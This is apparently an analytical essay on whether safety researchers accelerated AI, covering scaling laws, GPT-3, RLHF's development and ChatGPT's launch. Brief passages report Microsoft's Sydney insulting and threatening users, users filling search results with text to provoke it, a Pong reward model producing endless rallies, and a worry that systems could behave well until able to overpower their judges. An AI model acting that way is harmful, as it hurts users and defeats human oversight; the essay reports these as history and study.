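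Hestness, Narang and colleagues had already reported power laws at Baidu more than two years earlier, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They found them in translation, speech recognition, image processing and language modelling. They wrote about better products and planning computer systems, and stressed the importance of continued growth in computation. Amodei had worked on speech recognition at Baidu before he joined OpenAI, so the idea may have reached OpenAI partly from a commercial laboratory. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues also published similar formulas at about the time Kaplan's group finished, and his thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), builds on the Baidu work. If OpenAI had kept its formulas secret, others would still have had most of the evidence.

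OpenAI added advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text, but the advice was wrong. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and found that model size and text should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. They traced part of the error to the learning rate, which engineers lower gradually until the planned end of training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule for every run and compared models partway through, when the rate was still too high for a fair comparison.

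DeepMind then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia while using about two-thirds of the computation. The usual rule of thumb from this work is 20 tokens per parameter, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) also uses. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per parameter. By that rule, OpenAI should have used the same computation to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

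Kaplan's paper therefore encouraged companies to build larger models and led them to waste some of their computation for about two years. The encouragement probably mattered more, because a company that trains an inefficiently large model still learns how to run thousands of chips together. Open Philanthropy, which had given OpenAI $30 million, later paid for some of Kaplan's theoretical work on scaling laws, according to the acknowledgements in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021).

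### What rivals had built

The sizes below for models up to GPT-3 come from Brown and colleagues, most of the later ones from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the rest from the developers' announcements.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 0.36 |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8 |
| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 |
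| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, China | April 2021 | 200 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 204 |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | 137 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | August 2021 | 178 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 |

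Companies with no particular interest in AI safety had begun to build larger models before GPT-3. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, traces this "gold rush" to BERT. Even before BERT, Google researchers had built an LSTM language model with over a billion parameters in 2016 and a network with more than 100 billion a year later, though the latter used only a small fraction of its parameters for each word.

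But these models are not all independent of OpenAI's. BERT appeared four months after GPT-1, and Google made the smaller version the same size as GPT-1 to compare the two. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model was an enlarged GPT-2. By early 2020 Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. Without OpenAI, some of these projects would have looked different or started later.

Google's models also had other purposes. BERT learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, which helps a search engine interpret queries but makes BERT poor at generating text. T5 can generate text, but Google's researchers mainly adapted it to one task at a time with labelled examples. Neither led naturally to a single model that a user could direct in plain language. Meena came much closer to ChatGPT, because Google trained it to hold conversations.

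Meena is also the best evidence of how much Google was willing to spend. By Google's later count, training it took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of what GPT-3 took, although Meena had only about one sixty-seventh as many parameters. It took that much computation because Google trained it on the same conversations many times. So somebody at Google could already get approval for a run that large, but nobody there had used one to find out what a very large general model could do.

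Before GPT-3, others could look at the same trend and conclude that it was ending. Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model had scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model on one difficult reading test. A group of language researchers concluded in 2020 that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 beat Microsoft's score on that test by 8 points without being shown any examples, and by 18 points with them. Microsoft had the chips and its own 17-billion-parameter model, but it left the next tenfold increase to OpenAI.

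### The case that nobody else would have made the bet

Hao concludes that only OpenAI would have scaled language models as it did. She argues that before ChatGPT, no other company or investor, even in Silicon Valley, was willing to put nearly unlimited sums into scaling. A Chinese researcher told her that no team in China, however talented, would have received a billion dollars for a technology without clearly explaining what it would look like and what it was good for. OpenAI had wealthy founders, an unusual belief in AGI, and an exceptional fundraiser in Altman.

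Her reporting on what rivals did after GPT-3 supports this. Google's researchers were shocked that OpenAI had overtaken them with Google's own invention. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the computing power of its separate language and multimodal projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's researchers asked for similar resources, but the leadership wasn't interested, so the researchers had to scrape together chips themselves. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu built large models but treated them as one project among many.

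At DeepMind, the push to scale up language models came partly from a safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind in October 2019. Soon afterwards he circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for scaling and argued that language alone might be enough to reach general intelligence. Hao reports that DeepMind then put more resources into this work because of GPT-3. The result was Gopher, presented in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). Irving is listed last on the paper, a place that often goes to the senior researcher. Gopher is therefore poor evidence of what another company would have done without safety researchers.

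Remmelt Ellen, a critic from within the safety community, uses Hao's reporting to argue that Amodei and his colleagues removed most of the obstacles to OpenAI building ChatGPT. He says that if they had not scaled up so fast to GPT-2, Microsoft might not have invested and OpenAI might have run out of computing power. In the spring of 2019 Microsoft was considering its first billion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Bill Gates was the last prominent doubter. He wanted an AI that could read books and answer questions about them, and OpenAI's robot hand and video game player didn't impress him. In April a few researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which only just won him over. But Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, already supported the deal, so it might well have gone ahead despite Gates's doubts.

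Ellen overstates the case when he writes that Google refrained from training on copyrighted text and that nobody else had trained on a library-sized collection. Google trained T5 on pages from Common Crawl, a large copy of the public web that contains plenty of copyrighted writing. According to the GPT-3 paper, T5 processed about a trillion tokens in training, more than three times as many as GPT-3. Hao's claim that nobody moved until ChatGPT is true only of company strategy, since at least six other organisations had trained models of roughly GPT-3's size or larger by the end of 2021.

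### How far behind the rivals were

The first models of GPT-3's size from other companies appeared eleven months after it, and most of the others within nineteen months. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that participants at an October 2020 workshop on GPT-3 suggested a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results. Huawei and Naver announced their models six and seven months after the workshop.

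These delays measure how long it took to copy GPT-3, and copying is easier than going first. The later models share some of its arbitrary features. Jurassic-1 has 178 billion parameters, just above GPT-3's 175 billion, and its developers and DeepMind both trained on about 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI had. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this choice of token count to Kaplan's paper and to the GPT-3 setup. Without GPT-3, rivals would have had to find the size and settings themselves and justify the expense without an earlier example.

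Extending the earlier trend gives a different estimate. The largest models outside OpenAI grew from 0.36 billion to 17 billion parameters in the sixteen months before February 2020. At that pace, a model outside OpenAI would have reached 175 billion in about December 2020, seven months after GPT-3. That is probably too soon. Rivals needed at least eleven months even when they knew that such a model worked, and each step in the trend cost far more than the one before.

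GPT-3 took about 2.8 times as much computation as Meena, so if Google had only doubled the computation for its largest run every year, it would have reached GPT-3's level in about eighteen months, by the middle of 2021. It would still have had to choose a large general model over another chatbot, and Dean's failure to get his plan adopted suggests that decision could have taken longer. But Noam Shazeer had been asking Google to train a huge transformer since about 2017, and LaMDA was already a large general model that Google adapted for conversation.

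Without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 would therefore probably have arrived one to two years later. The delay could have been three years if the early disappointments had discouraged managers. A delay of much less than a year would have required another company to take a risk that none took even after OpenAI had.

GPT-3 also changed what other people worked on, which could have brought later models forward by more than GPT-3 itself was brought forward. Christiano recalled that John Schulman, whose team he credits with building ChatGPT, moved to language models after seeing how much GPT-3 outperformed other kinds of system. Christiano's main opponent in that discussion guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 increased total investment in AI more than the step from the improved GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. He gave no separate figures for GPT-3, and Hao's account of reluctant executives before ChatGPT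 is evidence against his guess.

### OpenAI without its safety researchers

The estimate of one to two years is for a world without any of OpenAI, including the many people there who had little to do with AI safety. If only the safety-motivated researchers had been missing, Radford would still have had GPT-1 and Sutskever would still have wanted to make it bigger. Altman and Brockman needed something impressive to show investors. OpenAI would very probably have scaled GPT-1 up to GPT-2 and continued from there.

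It would probably have moved more slowly, though. Amodei led the GPT-3 project and pushed for the hundredfold jump against colleagues who preferred smaller steps. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Tom Brown and Ben Mann did much of the engineering. All five later left to start Anthropic. Their departure doesn't prove that each had joined the work for the sake of safety, and the evidence for that motive is much better for Amodei than for the others. Irving's team had also built infrastructure for scaling and training language models alongside GPT-2, because it needed such models for experiments with human feedback. The GPT-3 paper thanks Irving and Christiano for early discussions of scaling.

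If OpenAI had instead grown its models tenfold at a time, it might have trained a model with about 15 billion parameters in 2020 and reached 175 billion in 2021, a delay of perhaps six months to a year. Microsoft's chips were arriving anyway, and someone at OpenAI would have wanted to use them.

Christiano conceded that the strongest argument against people like him lay in this work rather than in RLHF. He said he found the disagreement about it more interesting than the one about RLHF, but he did not concede that the work had done more harm than good. As a defender of RLHF, he had some reason to direct the criticism elsewhere, but he had discussed and encouraged this work himself. The contribution lists support him, since safety researchers had a much larger part in deciding the size and timing of GPT-3 than in inventing the transformer that made it possible.

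## Whether training on human feedback arrived early

Safety researchers deserve more credit or blame for RLHF than for any other part of ChatGPT. They developed it over about five years, and wrote at the time that they were doing it partly because they worried about future AI systems. This makes their motive easier to establish than the motive for GPT-3. It is harder to say whether engineers who only wanted a good product would have built RLHF, or something nearly as good, in time for ChatGPT.

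### How the method works

RLHF starts with a model that can already write passable answers, usually after supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two or more answers to a request, and a paid rater picks the best one. Raters compare answers because they find it hard to score single answers consistently. But reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model tries, and it may try millions, too many to pay people to read. Engineers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices.

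The reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If A gets 2.0 and B gets 0.9, the formula gives 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.1)), or 0.75. The error, calculated as in pre-training, is 0.29 if the rater picked A and 1.39 if the rater picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce this error over thousands of comparisons. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. Chess Elo ratings work in nearly the same way, and a difference of 1.1 corresponds to a lead of about 190 Elo points.

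In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm for this is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which John Schulman and others at OpenAI published in 2017. The reward model is only reliable on text like the text that raters have compared, so engineers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

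*R* = *r* − *β* × ln(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, *p*₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and *β* sets how heavily the model is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Suppose *β* is 0.2 and the model has become 20 times as likely to write an answer that scores 2.0. The penalty is 0.2 × ln 20, or about 0.6, which leaves about 1.4. An answer that scores 1.6 and is no more likely than before keeps its 1.6, so training favours it over the answer with the higher raw score.

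A flawed reward can lead to strange behavior. In one early experiment with the video game Pong, researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. The reward model learned to penalize losing points but not to reward scoring them, so the program sometimes played extremely long rallies.

### From TAMER to InstructGPT

Researchers had trained programs on human ratings for years before OpenAI existed. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas introduced TAMER in 2008. In TAMER, a person watches a program and rates its actions, and the program learns to predict the ratings. By 2012 Riad Akrour and his colleagues were fitting rewards to people's comparisons, the same basic approach as RLHF. Their tasks were much simpler, and they assumed the reward depended in a simple way on hand-chosen features.

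*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the approach work with large neural networks. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, included Dario Amodei and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Raters compared video clips one or two seconds long. After 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's real score. Teaching a simulated robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a good deal on most of them, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 for the raters, at the US minimum wage, and about $25 for the computing.

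Christiano wanted a language version by the first half of 2018, but the LSTM prototype of mid-2017 was too weak to scale up, and the project took more than a year longer than planned. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the first result, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model was trained with 5,000 human comparisons to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style, and raters preferred its text to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Summarization went less well. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences, perhaps because raters could quickly check that a copied sentence was accurate. Raters preferred the summaries of a program that copied the first three sentences of a news article.

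Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved how human feedback was collected. They trained their raters, answered the raters' questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the raters agreed with the researchers, which was 77 percent of the time. They then had raters compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by the people who posted them. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with feedback training 61 percent of the time, against 43 percent for a model ten times larger with only supervised fine-tuning. Summary length explained about a third of the advantage of feedback training in models with 6.7 billion parameters.

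OpenAI then applied the method to the wide range of tasks its customers requested. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs for the reward model to learn from. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so the comparison combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that followed it.

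### Why safety researchers wanted it

Christiano explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train it to take actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions of this to fail with very capable systems, because the consequences of an action can be too complicated for a person to judge, and because a system might behave well only until it could overpower the people judging it.

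Christiano hoped to fix these failures with more ambitious methods. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In amplification, people use AI helpers to judge work they could not judge alone. Both methods require a system to learn from expensive human judgements, which most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 considered impractical. RLHF was meant to show that it could be done. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, wanted to start with RLHF and then move on to the debate method, and he was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right place to try it.

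The papers of the time support this account. Christiano and Leike's team cited Nick Bostrom on the danger of AI systems whose goals differ from ours, and Stiennon and colleagues wrote that similar longer-term concerns partly motivated their work. By 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were also making a business case. They argued that, at least for the requests of OpenAI's customers, a company would get more for its money by aligning an existing model than by training a larger one. They also hoped that a cheap safety method would be more widely adopted. That hope is sensible, but a method that companies adopt because it improves their products will also increase sales.

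Christiano accepted that RLHF makes AI more useful. He thought it unwise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want, and compared this to lobbying against a better tax code so that the public will hate taxes more. This argument is about whether the acceleration did harm, not how large it was.

### Who else was working on it

Others were training language systems on human judgements by 2019. In July, two months before OpenAI's first language paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) described work at MIT that used reinforcement learning to improve chatbots. The researchers collected conversations between people and more than 40 chatbots over several months, and rewarded the system for long conversations and for cheerful replies from its human partner. They also penalised drift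 from the pre-trained model. Ziegler and colleagues say they took their drift penalty from this line of work, so an important part of RLHF came from outside the safety teams.

In September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's paper, Böhm and colleagues published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They fitted a reward model to 2,500 human ratings of summaries, used it to train summarisers, and reported that people preferred the resulting summaries to those of the best existing systems. They suggested that the idea could also improve other kinds of text generation. Julia Kreutzer and others had used human ratings as rewards in translation the year before.

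Small-scale training of language models on human feedback would therefore have happened by 2019 even without OpenAI. It's much less clear that anyone else was about to build InstructGPT. Jaques's group still used recurrent networks and had concluded that asking people to rate answers by hand doesn't scale, whereas OpenAI went on to show that it does. Böhm's group worked on a single task. Neither group had a model like GPT-3, or customers to supply tens of thousands of varied requests. OpenAI's work was also hard to reproduce. A faithful reproduction of its 2020 summarisation results still merited a paper four years later, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes many design choices that made the reproduction succeed.

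### What could have replaced it

A company without RLHF could still have made GPT-3 follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested several ways of doing so. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to each alternative, all based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A share of 50 percent would mean raters preferred each equally often.

| Alternative | Raters preferred InstructGPT |
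|---|---|
| GPT-3 as it was | 85% |
| GPT-3 with a prompt that included examples | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after training on T0 | 79% |

The prompt came from a contest between two of the researchers, who each spent an hour looking for the best one. FLAN, from Google, and T0, both published in 2021, are collections of standard language tasks with an instruction added to each. Training on them is called instruction tuning. The margins of error are two to four points, so the table can't reliably rank the alternatives against each other. In other comparisons, the same raters put supervised fine-tuning ahead of the prompt and slightly ahead of FLAN and T0.

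InstructGPT clearly beat the alternatives, FLAN and T0, but there were obvious ways to improve them. FLAN and T0 mostly contain tasks that a program can score, such as classification and short questions. These made up about 18 percent of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. A company with customers would soon have noticed the mismatch and collected better examples. The test also favoured InstructGPT, because the test requests came from the same source as its training material. But raters who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had.

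A closer substitute is to have a model write many answers, ask people to rate them, and fine-tune the model on the best ones. This needs neither a reward model nor PPO. OpenAI used this method for text-davinci-002, a model it sold in 2022. Its weakness is that it may treat all good answers alike. If every answer above some standard goes into the training set, the model learns to write a typical answer from that set, and the training doesn't push it to do better. Commenters under Christiano's post disagreed about whether the method counts as a simple form of reinforcement learning. If it does, a kind of RLHF would have existed even without PPO and reward models.

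People can also write down what is wrong with an answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method in which a model writes revisions of its answer based on a person's comments, and researchers train the model on the revision they select as best reflecting those comments. This worked only with large models. When told to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, and a version with about 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.7 percent of the time. Nobody could have used this method in 2019, but it became practical around the time companies began to need it.

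### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

Christiano published his post two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this. As far as he could see, RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and the most successful AI product up to then.

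Habryka was wrong about the difference. ChatGPT used a GPT-3.5 model, built on a newer and considerably stronger pre-trained model than GPT-3. ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and trained to hold conversations. Christiano thought it would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it by supervised learning on good dialogues. Habryka replied that good data for supervised learning would have been much harder to produce, and that the chatbot would have been harder to control and to keep from saying controversial things. Christiano agreed that supervised fine-tuning worked less well, but thought OpenAI had probably produced such data anyway. He believed earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

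The best available test compared text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers, with text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF with PPO. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 and a much less obvious one from 002 to 003. Another found 002 unimpressive in small Turing tests and ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI said it might train different models on different data.

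Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One commenter guessed that RLHF mostly prevents bad answers rather than improving good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how badly it can go wrong. An ordinary accuracy test would miss most of this benefit because it doesn't include thousands of people trying to make the chatbot misbehave.

Habryka saw a natural experiment in the chatbot that Microsoft released in its search engine Bing in February 2023. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what a company gets from the next best method, and he called the result "economically unviable". Others replied that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and early versions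 of Google's LaMDA did not, even though they were trained without RLHF. Sydney also drew on search results, which some users deliberately filled with text to provoke it.

Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the case proves little about supervised learning in general. It also counts partly against Habryka, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the product running. A company under competitive pressure was willing to sell a chatbot that behaved far worse than ChatGPT.

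They also disagreed about who else would have used RLHF. Habryka pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF programme before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which makes his point stronger. DeepMind had trained a chatbot, Sparrow, on human judgements by September 2022, but Irving was a senior member of that team, so it isn't an independent case either.

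Christiano's main example was Schulman, the reinforcement learning specialist whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano was confident that Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety himself, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka was right that Schulman was interested in safety, since Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on it with Amodei and Christiano in 2016. But Habryka was imagining that safety researchers had talked Schulman out of the work. If they had simply never developed RLHF, Schulman, who co-invented PPO, would still have been at OpenAI with a language model that often ignored instructions.

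The lack of independent teams is Habryka's best evidence, but it could also reflect a lack of commercial demand. Before 2022 few companies were selling a general language model, so few had a reason to pay for thousands of human rankings. Christiano said that his team had worked on RLHF before it mattered commercially, and that others would have done so once it did. He thought RLHF would have gone undeveloped only if cruder methods had worked just as well. This is plausible, but it also reduces the benefit he can claim, because the safety research that RLHF was supposed to enable mostly had to wait for larger models anyway.

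### Post-training after ChatGPT

Developers soon found simpler ways to use the same comparisons. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists several, including direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO needs no separate reward model because it uses the drift term from RLHF, *β* × ln(*p* / *p*₀), as the reward. It puts this term into the logistic formula and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) needs only a judgement of whether each answer is good or bad, not a comparison between answers. These methods suggest that the full 2022 procedure was not essential. They are only weak evidence that someone would have found a substitute in time, because DPO's inventors derived it from the mathematics of RLHF.

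By 2025 companies were also using a lot of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its R1 model, released that January. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem and rewards each answer according to how far it scores above their average. Companies had also begun to replace some human raters with AI models, as Christiano says he and others had expected. In 2026 human comparisons are one of several parts of post-training and contribute little to the gains in mathematics and code.

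The change is visible even in small experiments. *HAEPO* (2025) used Reddit posts like those in OpenAI's 2020 work to compare its own method with DPO and GRPO, on models of 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. For its own method and GRPO, a formula scored each summary on its overlap with a reference summary, its similarity in meaning and its length. People judged only the finished summaries.

If RLHF taught companies how to run reinforcement learning on large language models, then its developers also contributed to the reasoning models of 2025. Some of that experience was available outside RLHF, since Google had used reinforcement learning in 2016 to raise its translation system's BLEU scores. But that system used recurrent networks, and the first teams to apply reinforcement learning to models the size of GPT-3 did so for RLHF.

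### A few tenths of a percent

Long after publishing *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano added an estimate of his own effect on AI progress, partly in reply to Habryka and Nielsen. He "would wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

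The arithmetic is consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years (1,461 days) is 4.4 days. At 0.2 percent it would be 2.9 days, and at 0.5 percent it would be 7.3 days. His ranking gives another rough check. If each of the top 100 people had sped up progress by 0.3 percent, together they would account for about 30 percent of the progress, which is high but possible in a field where a few laboratories did much of the important work.

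The estimate is small partly because it covers one person. Eight people wrote OpenAI's first paper on language and human feedback, and others built the software or collected the data. If ten people had each contributed as much as Christiano, the total would be 3 percent, or about 44 days. The number ten is invented, but the larger figure is the fairer one to compare with claims that blame the safety community as a whole for RLHF.

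The estimate also stops at the end of 2020, almost two years before ChatGPT. It applies a percentage to the years in which Christiano did the work, but most of the commercial effect of RLHF came later, as did any investment that ChatGPT attracted. He considered this effect and wrote that bringing a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week would not do major harm. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, in which people underestimated AI for longer and then caught up abruptly, cancelling most of the time gained by the delay. Someone who rejects the overhang argument should probably arrive at a higher figure.

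Christiano expected a small number mainly because safety researchers were a small part of the field, they were not trying to speed it up, and each extra person adds less to a crowded subject. A commenter objected that progress on capabilities is easier than progress on alignment. Christiano replied that this would raise everyone's contribution to capabilities, leaving the safety researchers' share about the same. He also said that the details of a particular case could overturn this general expectation. RLHF is the obvious candidate, because few people were working on it and it made a big difference to users.

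The estimate of how much time RLHF saved depends most on the outcome chosen. The same experiments can give about three years if the outcome is a more pleasant assistant, or four days if it is a more capable machine. Raters preferred an InstructGPT model to one with 135 times as many parameters. If a company could have achieved the same improvement only by buying 135 times the computation, and computation grew fivefold a year, RLHF would have saved about three years. That figure is far too high as a measure of progress towards powerful AI, because a small model that is more pleasant to use still contains much less knowledge than a large one, and feedback training made the models slightly worse at some standard tests. Supervised fine-tuning would also have produced much of the improvement without RLHF.

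For a product like ChatGPT, the delay depends on when others would have started. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which gave at least one company a commercial reason to make a language model follow instructions. OpenAI's team needed two and a half years to get from its first language results to InstructGPT. A team of ordinary engineers starting in mid-2020 would have had no earlier results to build on, but it would have had a far better model from the beginning. At a similar pace, it would have had something like InstructGPT in early or mid-2023, about a year later than OpenAI did.

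A chatbot could have arrived sooner than that. By late 2022 a company could have trained one on good dialogues and highly rated answers. It would have been ruder and less reliable than ChatGPT, so the delay would have depended on how long the company's managers hesitated to release it. If they were as willing as Microsoft was with Sydney, they would hardly have hesitated, though Microsoft had already seen ChatGPT succeed. A delay of zero to six months seems reasonable.

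## How much ChatGPT's release sped up the industry

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind it had finished training early that year, so the release did not make AI more capable. If the release brought AGI closer, it did so by changing what other companies and investors were willing to pay for.

### A familiar model on a free web page

OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and trained both with the same methods. The main change was in the training data, for which trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with optional suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogue. It built ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 series and had already been selling another model from that series for months.

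But they had bought it through an interface for programmers and had to work out how to phrase their requests. Anyone could use ChatGPT for free on a web page and ask follow-up questions. One person who attended a planning meeting later recalled that, on standard tests, ChatGPT looked like the same model with a new interface.

The launch post credits nearly 90 people, with John Schulman first. They include Jan Leike, who ran OpenAI's alignment team, and Łukasz Kaiser, a co-inventor of the transformer who had since left Google. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system from December 2021 that searched the internet and wrote answers. The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, but only about a tenth used it every day. In a staff poll, most people guessed that ChatGPT would attract 10,000 to 50,000 users.

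ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Two months after the launch, The Verge reported more than 30 million users, while MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported 100 million. The larger figure matches an estimate that the bank UBS made from web traffic, so it is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Even 30 million was far more than OpenAI had prepared for.

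### Whether OpenAI was racing Anthropic

OpenAI nearly didn't release ChatGPT that year. According to a Forbes article quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Sam Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn to work on tools for particular fields. They changed their minds in November, after those tools failed to catch on inside the company and image generators such as Stable Diffusion excited the public.

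Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. Two members of the team told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote. He and Altman both thought it was important to release AI to the public quickly. In mid-November, Schulman set the release for November 30.

Hao and Warzel (2023), in *Inside the chaos at OpenAI*, put more weight on competition. They reported that word had spread inside OpenAI about a chatbot at Anthropic, and that the leadership then told employees to launch one within weeks. They interviewed ten current and former employees, most of them unnamed. The Verge also cites a New York Times report that some of the team feared competitors would release chatbots first. The employees who spoke to The Verge under their own names did not mention Anthropic, but they had some reason to prefer an account in which OpenAI was not rushing to beat a rival.

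Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot, Claude, in 2022. A commenter on LessWrong, who believed that details of it had leaked to OpenAI employees, thought there was only about a 30 percent chance that ChatGPT came about largely because someone had seen or heard of a Claude demonstration. That doubt seems sensible, because the rumour could easily have affected the release date but can't explain why OpenAI had a working chatbot to release. The team had been experimenting with one well before November.

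### What the rivals had and what they did

Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* reports that Google declared a "code red", Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, and China's technology companies rushed to build chatbots. The first public steps came within five months of ChatGPT's release.

| Company | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Investor in OpenAI since 2019 | Announced a larger investment, reportedly $10 billion, in January 2023; showed the Bing chatbot on 7 February |
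| Google | Meena (2020) and LaMDA (2021) | Announced Bard, based on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023; opened it to the public on 21 March |
| Meta | Galactica, withdrawn in November 2022 | Released Llama to researchers on 24 February 2023; formed a generative AI group days later |
| Baidu | Its Ernie language models | Presented Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 |
| Alibaba | Several large models | Presented Tongyi Qianwen in April 2023 |

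ChatGPT did not cause everything in the last column. Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing new funding in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Meta began training Llama in December, so it had probably planned the model before the release too. The decisions to release chatbots to the public are easier to attribute to ChatGPT, especially at Google, which MIT Technology Review described as "stung into action".

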